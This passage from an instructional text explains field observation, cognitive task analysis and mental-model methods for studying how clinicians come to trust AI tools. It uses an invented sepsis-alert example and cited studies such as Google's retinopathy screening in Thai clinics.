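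3. For most of the remaining time, the observer watches, asks questions and takes notes by hand. If the person goes down the corridor, the observer goes too.
4. In the last 15 minutes, the observer sums up what seemed to matter, and the person corrects it.

In a hospital, the team also needs permission from managers and patients, and it can't interrupt someone who is resuscitating a patient. For surgery and other group activities, Holtzblatt and Beyer suggest talking to one key person beforehand, watching without interrupting, and going over the events with that person immediately afterwards.

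### From notes to requirements

Within 48 hours of each visit, the observer recounts it to a small team, who ask questions and record the main points. InContext Design, Beyer and Holtzblatt's firm, recommends a team of four to six from different professions. Sending the whole team on every visit would be expensive, and people find it hard to behave naturally with five others watching.

During the meeting, the team draws the work in up to five kinds of diagram, which Beyer and Holtzblatt call work models. The ward examples are invented.

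| Diagram | What it shows | Example from the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Who is responsible for what, and who talks to whom | Nurses take their worries to a senior nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor |
| Sequence | The steps of a task, and where they go wrong | The steps between a raised pulse and the first dose of antibiotics |
| Artifact | How people organize and use forms, notes and screens | The folded sheet on which a nurse writes readings |
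| Physical | The layout of the workplace | The nearest free computer is at the far end of the corridor |
| Cultural | Policies, values and pressures | Junior staff hesitate to wake a consultant for what may be a false alarm |

Few teams have time for all five diagrams. For a single task, Beyer and Holtzblatt suggest the sequence and artifact diagrams. When trust matters, the flow and cultural diagrams are probably worth the extra effort, because they show who checks whom and what people are afraid of.

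After the last visit, the team combines its findings in an affinity diagram. They print each point from the meetings on its own sticky note and arrange the notes on a wall in groups, usually of four to six, without deciding on categories first. They label each group with a sentence in the users' voice, such as "I've usually made up my mind before the numbers are in the computer", and then sort the groups into larger themes. This takes two or three days.

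The following invented note comes from a visit to a ward that does not yet have the sepsis alert.

> The patient in bed 12 is due for readings at 14:00. His last set was at 10:00. At 14:10 the nurse finds a pulse of 104 and a temperature of 38.1, and writes them on a folded sheet she keeps in her pocket. She says he did the crossword yesterday and today can't follow a question. She phones the doctor at 14:20. The pharmacist is using the computer. The nurse types the readings in at 14:55.

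At 14:30, the alert would still have been using the 10:00 readings, and it might have shown "no" for a patient who already worried the nurse. A doctor who glanced at the screen after her call could have mistaken that "no" for a second opinion on the new readings. The team therefore requires the screen to show when staff took the readings behind each answer, and to replace "no" with "readings overdue" when a set is late.

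The team should check whether other nurses enter readings late before giving this requirement much weight. It will also need a prototype to learn whether doctors notice the time on the screen. The crossword is a separate finding. The software has no data on the patient's confusion, so the team adds it to the list of cues to ask experienced nurses about.

### What to look for when trust is at stake

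To learn how people come to trust an AI system too much or too little, observers need answers to a few specific questions, because a general study of a ward could produce many notes on unrelated problems such as parking and printers.

- Who checks the output, and when? Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an arrangement, evaluated on 20,258 English eye screenings, in which people assess every case that the software marks as diseased and a random 10% of those it marks as healthy. That second check would find only about a tenth of the cases that the software missed.
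- How much time do they have? Observers can time the gap between an output and the action that follows, and count the interruptions. If checking an alert takes two minutes and the nurse has thirty seconds, she won't check it.
- What other evidence do they use? They may look at the raw readings, examine the patient or ask a colleague. A colleague who has already seen the alert is not an independent source.
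- What workarounds have they found? Staff may keep notes on paper, share a login or silence an alarm. The observer has to ask why, because a silenced alarm could mean that staff distrust it or that a patient was trying to sleep.
- Whom do people blame for an error? AI scribes are programs that draft medical notes. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of online material, one clinician asked whether responsibility for an error lay with the user, "for not reviewing the note carefully enough", or with the developer. Staff who expect blame for overriding a system may follow advice that they doubt.
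- What do they know that the model doesn't? Besides what they notice at the bedside or hear from the family, this includes anything they haven't yet typed in.

### Eye screening in Thailand

The best-known field study of a medical AI system took place in Thai clinics that screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists (MIT Technology Review, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, 2020). Google had built a deep learning system that detected the disease in photographs of the eye. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how a Google team visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses.

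*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) also describes how the clinics worked without the AI. Nurses took the photographs, made a first assessment, and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, who was usually elsewhere. They typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and got an answer one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to tell whether disease was present but not how severe it was. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

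Nurses hoped to learn from the AI, and several also hoped to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one said. The second hope is a risk for trust calibration because a nurse who wants backing has a reason to welcome any result that supports her assessment, and a wrong result could convince the doctor as easily as a right one.

The AI could in principle give a result in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy, but in the clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google's engineers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold, while the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work.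 Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing the photographs, and they were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. The system also had to upload each image over the clinic's internet connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she and her colleagues had screened only ten in the first two hours.

The nurses may have been wrong about some of the rejected images, since a blurred photograph can hide disease. Lowering the threshold could therefore have been dangerous, so the researchers changed the procedure around the software instead. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and the clinics stopped automatically referring every patient with an ungradable image.

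A refusal doesn't fit in the four-way table of right and wrong advice, because it gives no advice, but it can still affect trust if the nurse thinks the answer is obvious. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which appears to be the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork, included 7,651 patients and reported that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. Nurses were editing photographs to get them accepted, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

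### Radiologists and a newer system

A more recent study, *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed clinicians before and during the introduction of an AI system. Before it arrived, many saw using it as a professional duty. One registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, said it would be "almost negligent not to look at it." Once it was in use, registrars complained that it raised false alarms, produced too much output and missed things. "It's too junior at the moment," said one. The researchers concluded that trust fell because the system performed worse than clinicians had been led to expect, not because they disliked innovation.

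This evidence comes from interviews, so it doesn't show how the clinicians behaved. A registrar who calls the AI "too junior" might ignore its correct findings, or might still look at its marks first and let them guide the search. An observer sitting beside the registrar could see whether they looked at the AI's output before doing their own reading. The first registrar's remark about negligence is also a reason to ask whether staff expect to be blamed for ignoring the system.

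### Control rooms and cockpits

Around 1990, sociologists and computer scientists from Lancaster University studied controllers at the London air traffic control center for an automation project. The controllers tracked each flight on a paper strip in a rack. They wrote instructions on the strips, arranged them by hand and pushed one out of line to draw attention to a problem. An electronic version could have sorted the strips automatically, but the fieldwork suggested that sorting by hand made controllers look at each new flight in relation to the others, which helped them notice conflicts. The researchers therefore kept manual sorting in their own design.

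Sorting strips looks like clerical work, and a controller asked to list her safety checks might not have mentioned it. If the computer had taken it over, controllers would have had one fewer chance to notice an error on the display. Designers of an AI tool for controllers should look for routines like this before automating them.

Observers in control rooms need security clearance and the consent of the staff, and they can't interrupt a controller who is talking to aircraft. Cockpits are even harder to observe, because there may be only one spare seat and American rules forbid airline crews from having non-essential conversations during taxiing, takeoff and landing, and generally below 10,000 feet. If a pilot switches off the autopilot during the approach, the observer has to wait until the aircraft has parked to ask why.

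Airlines observe ordinary flights through line operations safety audits. Trained observers sit in the spare seat and record hazards, errors and how the crew handled them, and the airline promises not to use the notes to discipline anyone. For vehicles with only one seat, such as construction machines, Holtzblatt and Beyer suggest filming about 30 minutes of work and watching it with the operator immediately afterwards. This could also work at a controller's desk or in a small aircraft, if everyone recorded agrees. Observers should also decide beforehand what to do if they notice a danger that the crew has missed, because they could not justify staying silent to protect the data.

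### Strengths and limits

The Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for usability practitioners, recommends contextual inquiry because data from people's own surroundings are more realistic than laboratory data. This is a considerable advantage for studying trust in AI, because poor lighting, a shared computer or a doctor who doesn't believe the nurses can affect whether people follow a system's advice. A laboratory test will include these factors only if someone already knows they matter.

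The method is slow, however. If a team makes 16 two-hour visits and four people spend two hours discussing each one, that takes 160 hours, not counting travel or building the affinity diagram. The findings also depend heavily on the observer. An engineer may notice the slow network but miss the nurse's fear of the consultant. Sending people from different professions helps, although they may all share the project's assumption that the ward needs an AI system.

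Observers also change what they observe. A nurse may check an alert more carefully when a visitor is watching, which would make over-reliance look rarer than it is. The visitor's questions have an effect too. Holtzblatt and Beyer report that people become more aware of their own actions during a visit and start pointing things out unprompted. That helps the team learn how the work is done, but the team shouldn't treat counts from these visits as rates of reliance.

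Before the alert exists, observers can only watch how staff treat its nearest equivalents, such as heart monitor alarms or a junior colleague's warning. If nurses silence most alarms without looking, the designers have good reason to worry that staff will treat the new alert the same way, but they can't be sure. Beede's team already had working software to install in the clinics, so it could find out how often the software rejected images there.

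Even with a working system, observers will rarely see an uncommon error. Suppose the alert misses one case of sepsis on a ward every two weeks. Sixteen two-hour visits cover 32 of the 336 hours in two weeks, so an observer has less than a one in ten chance of being present for the missed case. Even then, the observer might not recognize it, because the patient may just look tired at that point. Designers can learn about such cases by interviewing experienced staff, who will have seen them over the years, about past incidents.

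## Interviewing experts with cognitive task analysis

If a researcher asks an experienced nurse how she recognizes sepsis, she will probably list a fast pulse, a fever and low blood pressure, as a textbook does. She may not mention the patient who worried her because he hadn't touched his breakfast. Noticing such signs has become automatic for her, like other habits that people leave out when they describe their work.

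These omissions matter to designers of AI systems because users may need the missing details to recognize that an output is wrong. Cognitive task analysis is a way to recover them. Interviewers usually ask experts about particular cases rather than their rules, then question them closely about what they noticed.

### What surgeons leave out

The best-known measurements come from surgery. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, in the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five used visual aids and surgical instruments while describing it, and one, picked at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the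 necessary decision steps. The interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the other two methods did. Only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so some of the difference may have been due to that surgeon.

A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), compared the same people with and without prompting. The researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open the airway, and then interviewed them about it. They checked what each surgeon said against a list of 46 steps, which they had also interviewed three other surgeons to compile. While teaching, the surgeons left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In the interview, they described 20 steps before prompting and 31 after it.

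The list contained only five decisions, so the 73% is a rough figure. The researchers also worked from transcripts, so an action that a surgeon demonstrated without comment would probably have counted as an omission. Silent demonstrations can't explain the missing decisions, because students can't see a decision. Even with prompting, the average surgeon left out 15 steps, which is a good reason to interview several people.

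Both procedures have a more or less fixed order, which makes omissions easy to count. Nobody can write a complete list of steps for noticing that a ward patient looks wrong, so the 70% figure may not apply to the sepsis alert, though experts almost certainly leave things out when they describe that work too.

### The critical decision method

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, published the critical decision method with two colleagues in 1989. The interviewer spends up to two hours on one difficult incident and goes through it several times. Militello (2026) writes in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that talking about a real event helps experts give accurate details they would otherwise struggle to put into words.

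Suppose the sepsis team interviews a nurse with 15 years' experience on surgical wards. The interviewer first helps her choose the kind of incident the team needs by asking, "Can you think of a patient you were worried about before the readings looked bad?" She remembers a woman recovering from bowel surgery and tells the story from beginning to end.

They then build a timeline. The interviewer repeats the story, writes down the times and lets the nurse correct them. The woman sent back her tea at 19:30. At 20:00 her pulse was 88 and her temperature 36.4, both normal. The nurse went back to her at 20:40 and phoned the doctor ten minutes later, but the woman's blood pressure didn't fall until 22:00. The timeline reveals a gap in the story. The next readings weren't due until midnight, and the nurse has said only that she "kept an eye on her".

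The interviewer therefore goes back to 20:40 and asks for more detail. *Exploring Macrocognitive Healthcare Work*, by Moon, Hoffman and colleagues, lists questions that suit this stage, such as "What did you expect to see or hear?", "Did this remind you of anything?" and "What might someone else have missed?" The nurse now recalls several details that were missing from the first account. The woman had complained about the tea every evening until then, but this time she just pushed it away. Her hands were cold. She was also taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so a pulse of 88 was fast for her.

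Finally, the interviewer changes the facts and asks "what if". Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, asked specialists how they would have responded if their patient had caught a different type of pathogen. The nurse might be asked "What if her hands had been warm?" or "What would a new nurse have done at 20:00?" If the nurse says she would have waited until midnight had the hands been warm, the cold hands probably mattered more to her than the tea. Asking "What if the screen had shown 'no'?" would only produce a guess, because she has never used the alert.

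Researchers have used the method to study sepsis in children. Militello trained a team at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center that interviewed four interns, four senior residents and six faculty physicians about patients with suspected or confirmed sepsis. The 14 interviews produced accounts of 23 incidents. At least two analysts separately extracted the cues from each account, then met to agree on a list. One important cue was capillary refill, the time skin takes to regain its color after someone presses it. Physicians assessed it in different ways, so the team made a separate inventory of what the physicians looked at and felt for.

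The hospital turned the incidents into training scenarios, and trainers cooled the mannequin's hands and feet with ice. Before introducing the scenarios, the researchers tried them on 18 physicians, who recognized sepsis in 19 of 54 simulated cases. Militello describes this study as evidence that experienced physicians were more likely than residents to recognize sepsis. Their odds were 2.6 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so there may have been no difference. The list of cues is more useful to designers of an alert, because software that reads only vital signs and blood results has no information about cues such as cold feet.

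### Applied cognitive task analysis

The critical decision method takes practice. Militello reports that new interviewers find it hard to get a suitable incident from an expert and sometimes end up with a jumbled account. The US Navy wanted a method its instructors could use without a background in psychology, so in the 1990s Militello led a team that developed applied cognitive task analysis. It consists of three techniques, which interviewers can use together or separately.

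To make a task diagram, the expert divides a job into three to six steps and says which ones require difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less. A ward nurse might list taking readings, entering them, judging the patient's condition and deciding whom to call. The interviewer would then concentrate on the last two.

The knowledge audit collects short examples of different kinds of expertise, such as predicting what will happen, noticing anomalies, improvising and making up for the limits of equipment. After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and what makes that part of the job hard. The questions about equipment are especially useful for studying trust because they ask, for example, when a monitor's reading conflicted with the expert's own judgement. A nurse might describe doubting a fingertip oxygen sensor when a patient's hands are cold, because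 the sensor works badly in that condition.

Researchers often adapt these questions. *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy* used questions about each step of keyhole surgery to remove part of a kidney, and added one about information that surgeons needed but didn't have. Militello also describes a version from MITRE, an American research organization, with questions about how people and machines work together.

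In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared case, either on paper or in a simulator. The interviewer then goes through the main events and asks what the expert thought was happening, which cues mattered and what mistakes a less experienced person might make. Olin, Klinga and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, used a similar method with 15 anesthesia nurses and doctors in Finland. They showed participants charts of two busy situations, based on earlier observations, and asked about similar moments in their own work. Half of these interviews took 31 minutes or less.

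Militello tested the techniques with psychology graduate students who were new to cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, the students got accurate and relevant information from firefighters and Navy electronic warfare technicians. Militello had helped create the method she was evaluating, but the raters who judged the students' material did not know which interview group each student had been in.

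### Goal-directed task analysis

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed goal-directed task analysis to find out what people need to know to keep track of a changing situation. She calls this kind of tracking situation awareness and divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next.

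The interviewer asks experts for their main goals, breaks these into smaller ones, and writes the decisions behind each as questions. For every question, the expert says what they would ideally want to know, even if no existing screen shows it. On the ward, one question might be "Is this patient getting worse?" The nurse needs to know the latest pulse and when someone took it (perception), how far it is from this patient's usual pulse (understanding), and how the patient is likely to be at the next check (prediction). A screen that shows only "yes" or "no" leaves out the facts she would use to check the answer.

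In 1994, Endsley and Mark Rodgers published an analysis of this kind for air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports. The method suits projects like that, in which designers may replace the displays, because it does not assume that the present equipment will stay. However, it reveals more about what information people need than about how they recognize it. The analysis might list "patient's general appearance", for example, but designers would still need an incident interview to learn about the tea.

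### Choosing a technique

| Technique | The interviewer starts from | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision method | A difficult incident that the expert remembers | Unusual cases and cues that experts rarely mention |
| Task diagram | The main steps of the job | Getting to know unfamiliar work quickly |
| Knowledge audit | Short examples of skill | Everyday expertise, or interviewers with little training |
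| Simulation interview | A prepared case | Comparing how several people judge the same case |
| Goal-directed task analysis | The expert's goals | Deciding what information a display should contain |

Many projects combine the critical decision method with cognitive task analysis. *Designing for implementation*, a study of how hospital trauma staff in Alberta screen patients for partner violence, used the critical decision method for critical or atypical cases and cognitive task analysis for routine work.

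Having a second technique ready is sensible. Moon and colleagues conducted 60 interviews at seven American healthcare sites but could complete the critical decision method in only ten. When asked for a recent case with a difficult decision, interviewees often couldn't give a suitable one. Moon and colleagues concluded that most clinical decisions weren't difficult, and that staff had more trouble with other parts of their work, including the technology. Some of these decisions may also have become so automatic that they no longer felt like decisions.

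### The decision requirements table

A two-hour interview can fill dozens of pages, so designers need a shorter summary, such as a decision requirements table, which has a row for each important decision. The columns that Moon and colleagues used include why the decision is difficult, which cues and strategies people use, and what mistakes inexperienced people make. To study trust, the sepsis team adds columns for the cues that the model lacks and for what should make a nurse doubt the alert. Here is one row from the team's table, with its columns listed down the page.

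| Column | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Decision | Does this patient need a doctor before the next readings are due? |
| Why it is hard | Early sepsis can look like pain, dehydration or a slow recovery from surgery, and some drugs hide a fast pulse |
| Cues used | A change from the patient's usual behavior, cold hands, slow capillary refill, a pulse that is fast for this patient |
| Usual novice error | Comparing each reading with the textbook range and feeling reassured when all of them are normal |
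| Cues the model lacks | Behavior, the look and feel of the skin, relatives' remarks, the drug chart, readings not yet entered |
| Reasons to doubt a "no" | The patient has changed since the last entered readings, or takes a beta-blocker |
| Reasons to doubt a "yes" | The pulse was taken just after exercise and is normal when repeated |

Based on this row, the designers could try listing the patient's beta-blocker on the screen beside a "no", or reminding nurses that the alert doesn't take behavior into account. The row also suggests that staff have information the software lacks, so the hospital can reasonably expect them to catch some wrong outputs.

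But experts can be wrong about which cues are useful. The team can check its 200 past cases to see whether patients on beta-blockers are unusually common among the wrong "no" outputs. If they aren't, a warning about the drug might only make nurses reject good advice. Bedside cues are harder to check this way, because staff often don't record that a patient was unusually quiet or had cold hands.

### What interviews with clinicians have found

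Expertise affects whether people have anything to compare an AI system's output with. Children with congenital heart disease, a heart defect present from birth, often arrive at emergency departments with breathing or stomach symptoms that resemble heart failure. In *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition to Inform the Design of a Congenital Heart Disease*, Assadi, Laussen and colleagues (2022) used the critical decision method to interview six heart specialists and seven emergency physicians at a children's hospital. They sorted 1,087 remarks into eight kinds of thinking. Of the specialists' remarks, 59% were about making sense of the situation or anticipating what would happen, while 55% of the emergency physicians' remarks were about making sense of the situation or managing its complexity, for example by ordering a wide range of tests.

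The specialists started from the child's particular defect. One said that hearing a patient's age and type of heart repair was enough to create "an expectation of where things are at." The emergency physicians, who see every kind of illness, kept a longer list of possible causes. Assadi and colleagues used the findings to design a prototype decision support application.

A specialist might notice immediately that an AI's output didn't fit a child's defect, while an emergency physician might need the screen to show what is normal for that child. Assadi and colleagues cite a Michigan survey about children with a severe defect that lowers their blood oxygen. Of the general emergency physicians, 52% were unsure what level to expect and another 18% gave a wrong figure. These physicians would have had little basis for judging an AI's advice about such a child's oxygen level.

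The interviews don't show which group made better decisions, because each physician described a different case. The interviewer also worked in the specialists' unit, which may have influenced what both groups told her.

Islam and colleagues interviewed ten infectious disease specialists with an average of 18.5 years' experience. Cases became difficult when the patient didn't fit a familiar pattern, when information was missing or contradictory, and when the physician felt fear or social pressure. The specialists often dealt with this by watching and waiting instead of prescribing antibiotics at once. One specialist was much more comfortable with a plan after three days of seeing the patient relax and go out for cigarettes than after 20 minutes of data.

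A yes-or-no alert fits badly with that way of working. A doctor who sees "yes" and decides to repeat the blood test in two hours has neither followed nor rejected the alert, so the designers need to decide how to count such cases. The interviews also suggest that doctors may follow a wrong "yes" because of social pressure, which better information on the screen would not remove. One specialist said that withholding antibiotics is "still perceived as not doing anything", and that colleagues excuse a complication of treatment more readily than a complication of waiting.

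Interviews can also influence the model itself. Smith, Zhang and MacLellan (2022), in *Do it Like the Doctor*, wanted to design software to detect a collapsed lung in ultrasound videos, but had only 62 videos from an army medical center to train it on. They asked two doctors to think aloud while diagnosing 12 videos, and prompted them only after more than a few seconds of silence. Both doctors relied mainly on the pleural line, a bright line where the lung meets the chest wall, and on whether it moved. Only one doctor always used ribs or muscle to find the line.

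Smith and colleagues used the results to recommend a design but did not report a finished model. A model that looked for the same features as doctors might give explanations that are easier to check, because a doctor can verify "no movement at the pleural line" on the screen. However, the two doctors diagnosed all 12 videos correctly, so the sessions show little about how experts handle cases they might get wrong.

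The most direct evidence that such interviews can lead to a useful interface comes from conventional software for colorectal cancer screening. Militello's team found that primary care clinicians often asked patients about earlier tests because searching the electronic record took too long. The team built a display that gathered the test history in one place, then compared it with the ordinary record system. Ten clinicians answered questions about mock patients more accurately with the new display, and took an average of 187 seconds instead of 263. The comparison doesn't show how much the interviews contributed, because a good designer might have improved on the old system without them.

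Medical researchers have mostly used these methods to study routine work. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of clinicians' decisions, 30 of them in surgery. The critical decision method was the most common technique, used in 37 studies. Sixty-four studies covered routine events, 13 covered challenging ones and three covered rare events or anomalies. Only seven were meant to establish whether a support tool was needed, although the review excluded studies of software usability and may have missed some design work. The review did not assess the studies' risk of bias, so it doesn't show how well the methods work.

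### How far to trust the answers

A weakness of the critical decision method is its reliance on memory. A nurse who knows that her patient turned out to have sepsis may remember being more worried than she was. Militello cites a 1987 study in which people described incidents in the same way three and five months after their first interview, but people can also repeat a mistaken story consistently. Interviewers can at least check the times and readings in an account against the patient's record. White (2018), in *Physician Cognitive Processes During Trauma Resuscitations*, added eye tracking, which records where doctors looked without relying on their memory. Prepared cases reduce the problem further, because the interviewer knows exactly what information the expert had.

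The analysts' judgement affects the results too. In the heart disease study, two people coded interviews separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, a high figure on a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect. But they reached it by repeatedly comparing and discussing their work, and one of them then coded the remaining interviews alone. Assadi and colleagues also asked each physician to check a summary of their own interview, which can catch misunderstandings but not things the physician never noticed. Militello mentions another check, in which an independent group of nurses judged findings from interviews with other nurses to be accurate, specific and useful.

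Studies with six or ten experts can easily miss a cue that only some experts use. Researchers often stop when new interviews no longer add new themes. Assadi and colleagues reported reaching this point after interviewing five specialists and six emergency physicians, but all of them worked at the same hospital and may have shared the same habits. Militello, Salwei and colleagues studied a larger group in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, adapting the methods for 102 anesthesiologists who worked through simulated emergencies at several sites.

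More interviews also bring more disagreement. In the infectious disease study, a specialist said that ten radiologists might have given ten different answers about one choice of scan. The team shouldn't average out these differences. Two experts who disagree are sometimes both right, but about different patients. If two senior nurses disagree about whether cold hands matter, the table should record the disagreement, and the designers should look for outcome data before building the cue into the screen.

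Cognitive task analysis takes considerable time. Moon and colleagues' 60 interviews took about 49 hours, and the analysis took more. They prepared decision requirements tables for only 19 of the interviews. A small team can save time by using the task diagram to find the two or three most important decisions and holding long interviews only about those.

Language models may eventually make some of this work easier. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on experts' own explanations. A model analyzes decisions that experts have made and writes out the knowledge that seems to lie behind them, so that novices can learn from it. This could work well where the records contain everything the expert used, but the ward's records don't. From the charts, a model might infer that the nurse had called the doctor about a pulse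 of 88, because nobody had recorded the tea or the cold hands. The sepsis team needs those cues most, since the alert lacks them too.

### When the experts have never used the AI

Experienced nurses know how to recognize a sick patient, but they cannot learn how the alert fails before it exists. Once it is in use, some of their skills may matter less, and new ones become important, such as noticing that the alert is using old readings.

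In 2019, the US Army authorized work on helicopters that would fly farther and faster than any existing ones and use much more automation. It wanted to know how many crew members they would need. No pilot had flown one, so Militello's team used cognitive task analysis to identify what crews already found difficult, and combined it with other methods, including computer models of the work, to estimate what would be difficult in the new aircraft. After nine months, the team advised the Army to keep full crews for complex attack and reconnaissance missions, but thought smaller crews would probably be feasible for predictable missions such as resupply. Only experience with the aircraft could show whether these forecasts were right.

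The hospital is in an easier position because it can run the alert on past patients. The team could choose several of the 40 cases in which the alert was wrong and use them in simulation interviews. Each nurse would assess the patient first, then see the alert's output and explain what, if anything, made her doubt it. If experienced nurses spot the error in a case, the team can try to make the cue they used easier for others to see. If none of them do, the hospital shouldn't rely on its staff to catch that kind of error.

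Paper cases leave out most of what a nurse would see and feel at the bedside, so she might do better with a real patient. She might also do worse if she misunderstands the alert. For example, if she assumes that it takes account of the drug chart, she has no reason to check for a beta-blocker herself.

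## Finding and correcting what users believe about the AI

Skill at reading handwritten digits, which almost every adult has, does little to help people predict which digits a computer will misread. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, showed 58 students examples of digits that a simple program had read correctly or misread, then asked them to predict how it would read new ones. The program had misread half of the test digits, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The students scored between 51% and 56%, depending on which examples they had seen.

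Users need to predict an AI's mistakes when they can't check every answer it gives. A nurse on a busy ward, for example, has to choose which of a sepsis alert's answers to check, so she needs to know where it tends to fail. Her mental model of the alert is what she believes about how it works, when it fails and how to use it. Interviews about expert work show what she knows about sepsis, but she could know a great deal about sepsis and still have a poor mental model of the alert.

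### Drawing out a mental model

Users' answers to "Do you understand how it works?" mostly reflect how confident they feel. The review *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) lists 11 better methods, with their strengths and weaknesses. Think-aloud sessions, prediction tasks and teach-back would all suit the ward.

In a think-aloud session, the user says what she is thinking as she works through cases. A nurse who sees the AI answer "no" might say, "Fine, it'll have allowed for her tablets." The remark reveals a false belief that the AI accounts for the patient's medication, which nobody had thought to ask about. The method produces detailed material, but transcribing and analyzing it takes a long time.

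In a prediction task, the user sees a case and says what the AI will do, how sure she is and why. This is quicker, but the team has to choose the cases carefully. For example, it could show a nurse two versions of the same patient that differ only in whether the patient takes a beta-blocker. The alert has no drug data, so it gives the same answer for both. If the nurse predicts different answers, she probably thinks the alert uses the drug chart.

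In teach-back, the user explains the system in their own words, as if to a new colleague. Researchers break the explanation into single statements and compare them with an expert's. People often overestimate how well they understand a complicated system, and explaining it can show them what they don't understand. Researchers can also ask the user when the system might give a wrong answer. A user who can't think of a case may trust the system too much, or may just not have used it for long.

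Users sometimes defend a mistaken belief against the evidence with arguments that *Measures for explainable AI* calls "knowledge shields". For instance, a nurse who sees an alert miss a case might decide that someone typed in the wrong pulse, and go on believing that the alert doesn't miss any. An interviewer can test this by showing her a missed case in which all the readings were correct.

The order of the tasks matters, because explaining a system also helps people learn about it. It makes sense to start with think-aloud and prediction, then do teach-back, and correct mistakes only after that. Nurses who have done these tasks are no longer typical users, so the team should recruit others for later tests. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests that 10 to 12 representative people are enough for this kind of study. It also recommends using more than one method, citing an experiment in which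 people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do.

### The Mental Model Matrix

Answers from these sessions can be hard to compare, because one nurse may talk about blood tests and another about false alarms. Gary Klein's group at the training company ShadowBox sorts them with a grid called the Mental Model Matrix. At first, the group defined a mental model as someone's understanding of how something works. According to ShadowBox's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, a field study of eight operators who ran petrochemical plants from control panels led the group to add three things to that definition: how the system fails, how people work around its problems and what confuses them.

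ShadowBox's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a version of the matrix for AI, in which the four boxes cover how the system works, how it fails, how to make it work and how the user gets confused. The sepsis team could fill in the matrix twice, once from its own knowledge of the alert and once from what a nurse says after trying the alert on a dozen past cases. The nurse's answers here are invented.

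| | What the team knows | What one nurse says |
|---|---|---|
| **How the system works** | It uses the vital signs and blood results that staff have entered | "It goes through the whole chart" |
| **How the system fails** | It misses changes since the last readings, and can miss sepsis when a drug slows the pulse. It can give a false "yes" if someone takes the pulse just after exercise | "It goes off when there's nothing wrong" |
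| **How to make the system work** | Enter readings at once, check their time, and repeat a surprising pulse after the patient has rested | "You just leave it running" |
| **How the user gets confused** | Staff may treat a "no" as an all-clear, or think it covers readings that are still on paper | "New staff will panic when they see a yes" |

The nurse knows about false alarms but doesn't mention missed cases. She may have noticed only the false alarms. She also believes the alert checks the whole chart, so she has a reason to find a "no" reassuring.

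Some of these problems call for a change to the software. If most nurses think a "no" covers readings they haven't entered yet, a clearer screen will probably help more than a lecture. Training is more useful for things that are hard to show on a screen, such as which patients the alert tends to get wrong.

The evidence for the matrix is thin. The experience of eight operators in one industry may be enough to suggest four categories, but it doesn't show that filling in the matrix improves anyone's reliance on AI. ShadowBox also sells this service, and one of its stated aims is to increase AI adoption. That aim can conflict with calibration, because users who learn how a system fails may reasonably decide to use it less.

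### Teaching failures through cases

A cognitive tutorial is a short course on how a particular system behaves, including where it goes wrong and what to do about it. ShadowBox places it between an instruction manual and a training module, and gives machine translation as an example. Many people know how to operate a translation program but not why it makes mistakes. A tutorial is meant to teach them in one session what experienced users have learned from many errors.

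Linja developed a version called explicit rule learning. The teacher looks for patterns in the system's errors and writes each as an if-then rule on a one-page card. One rule for the digit-reading program was that it often reads a zero as a six when the writer hasn't closed the loop. The card showed zeros that followed the rule and zeros that didn't, along with how often the rule held (the program had read 78 of 100 open zeros as sixes). Learners then predicted the program's answers to new cases and found out after each one whether they were right and which rule applied.

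The sepsis team can look for rules in its 200 past cases. Suppose the alert gave a "no" in 120 of them and was wrong in 24. (Its other 16 errors were false alarms.) The "no" was wrong for 10 of the 20 patients taking a beta-blocker, but for only 14 of the other 100. The rule could be: "If the patient takes a beta-blocker, a 'no' is much less reliable."

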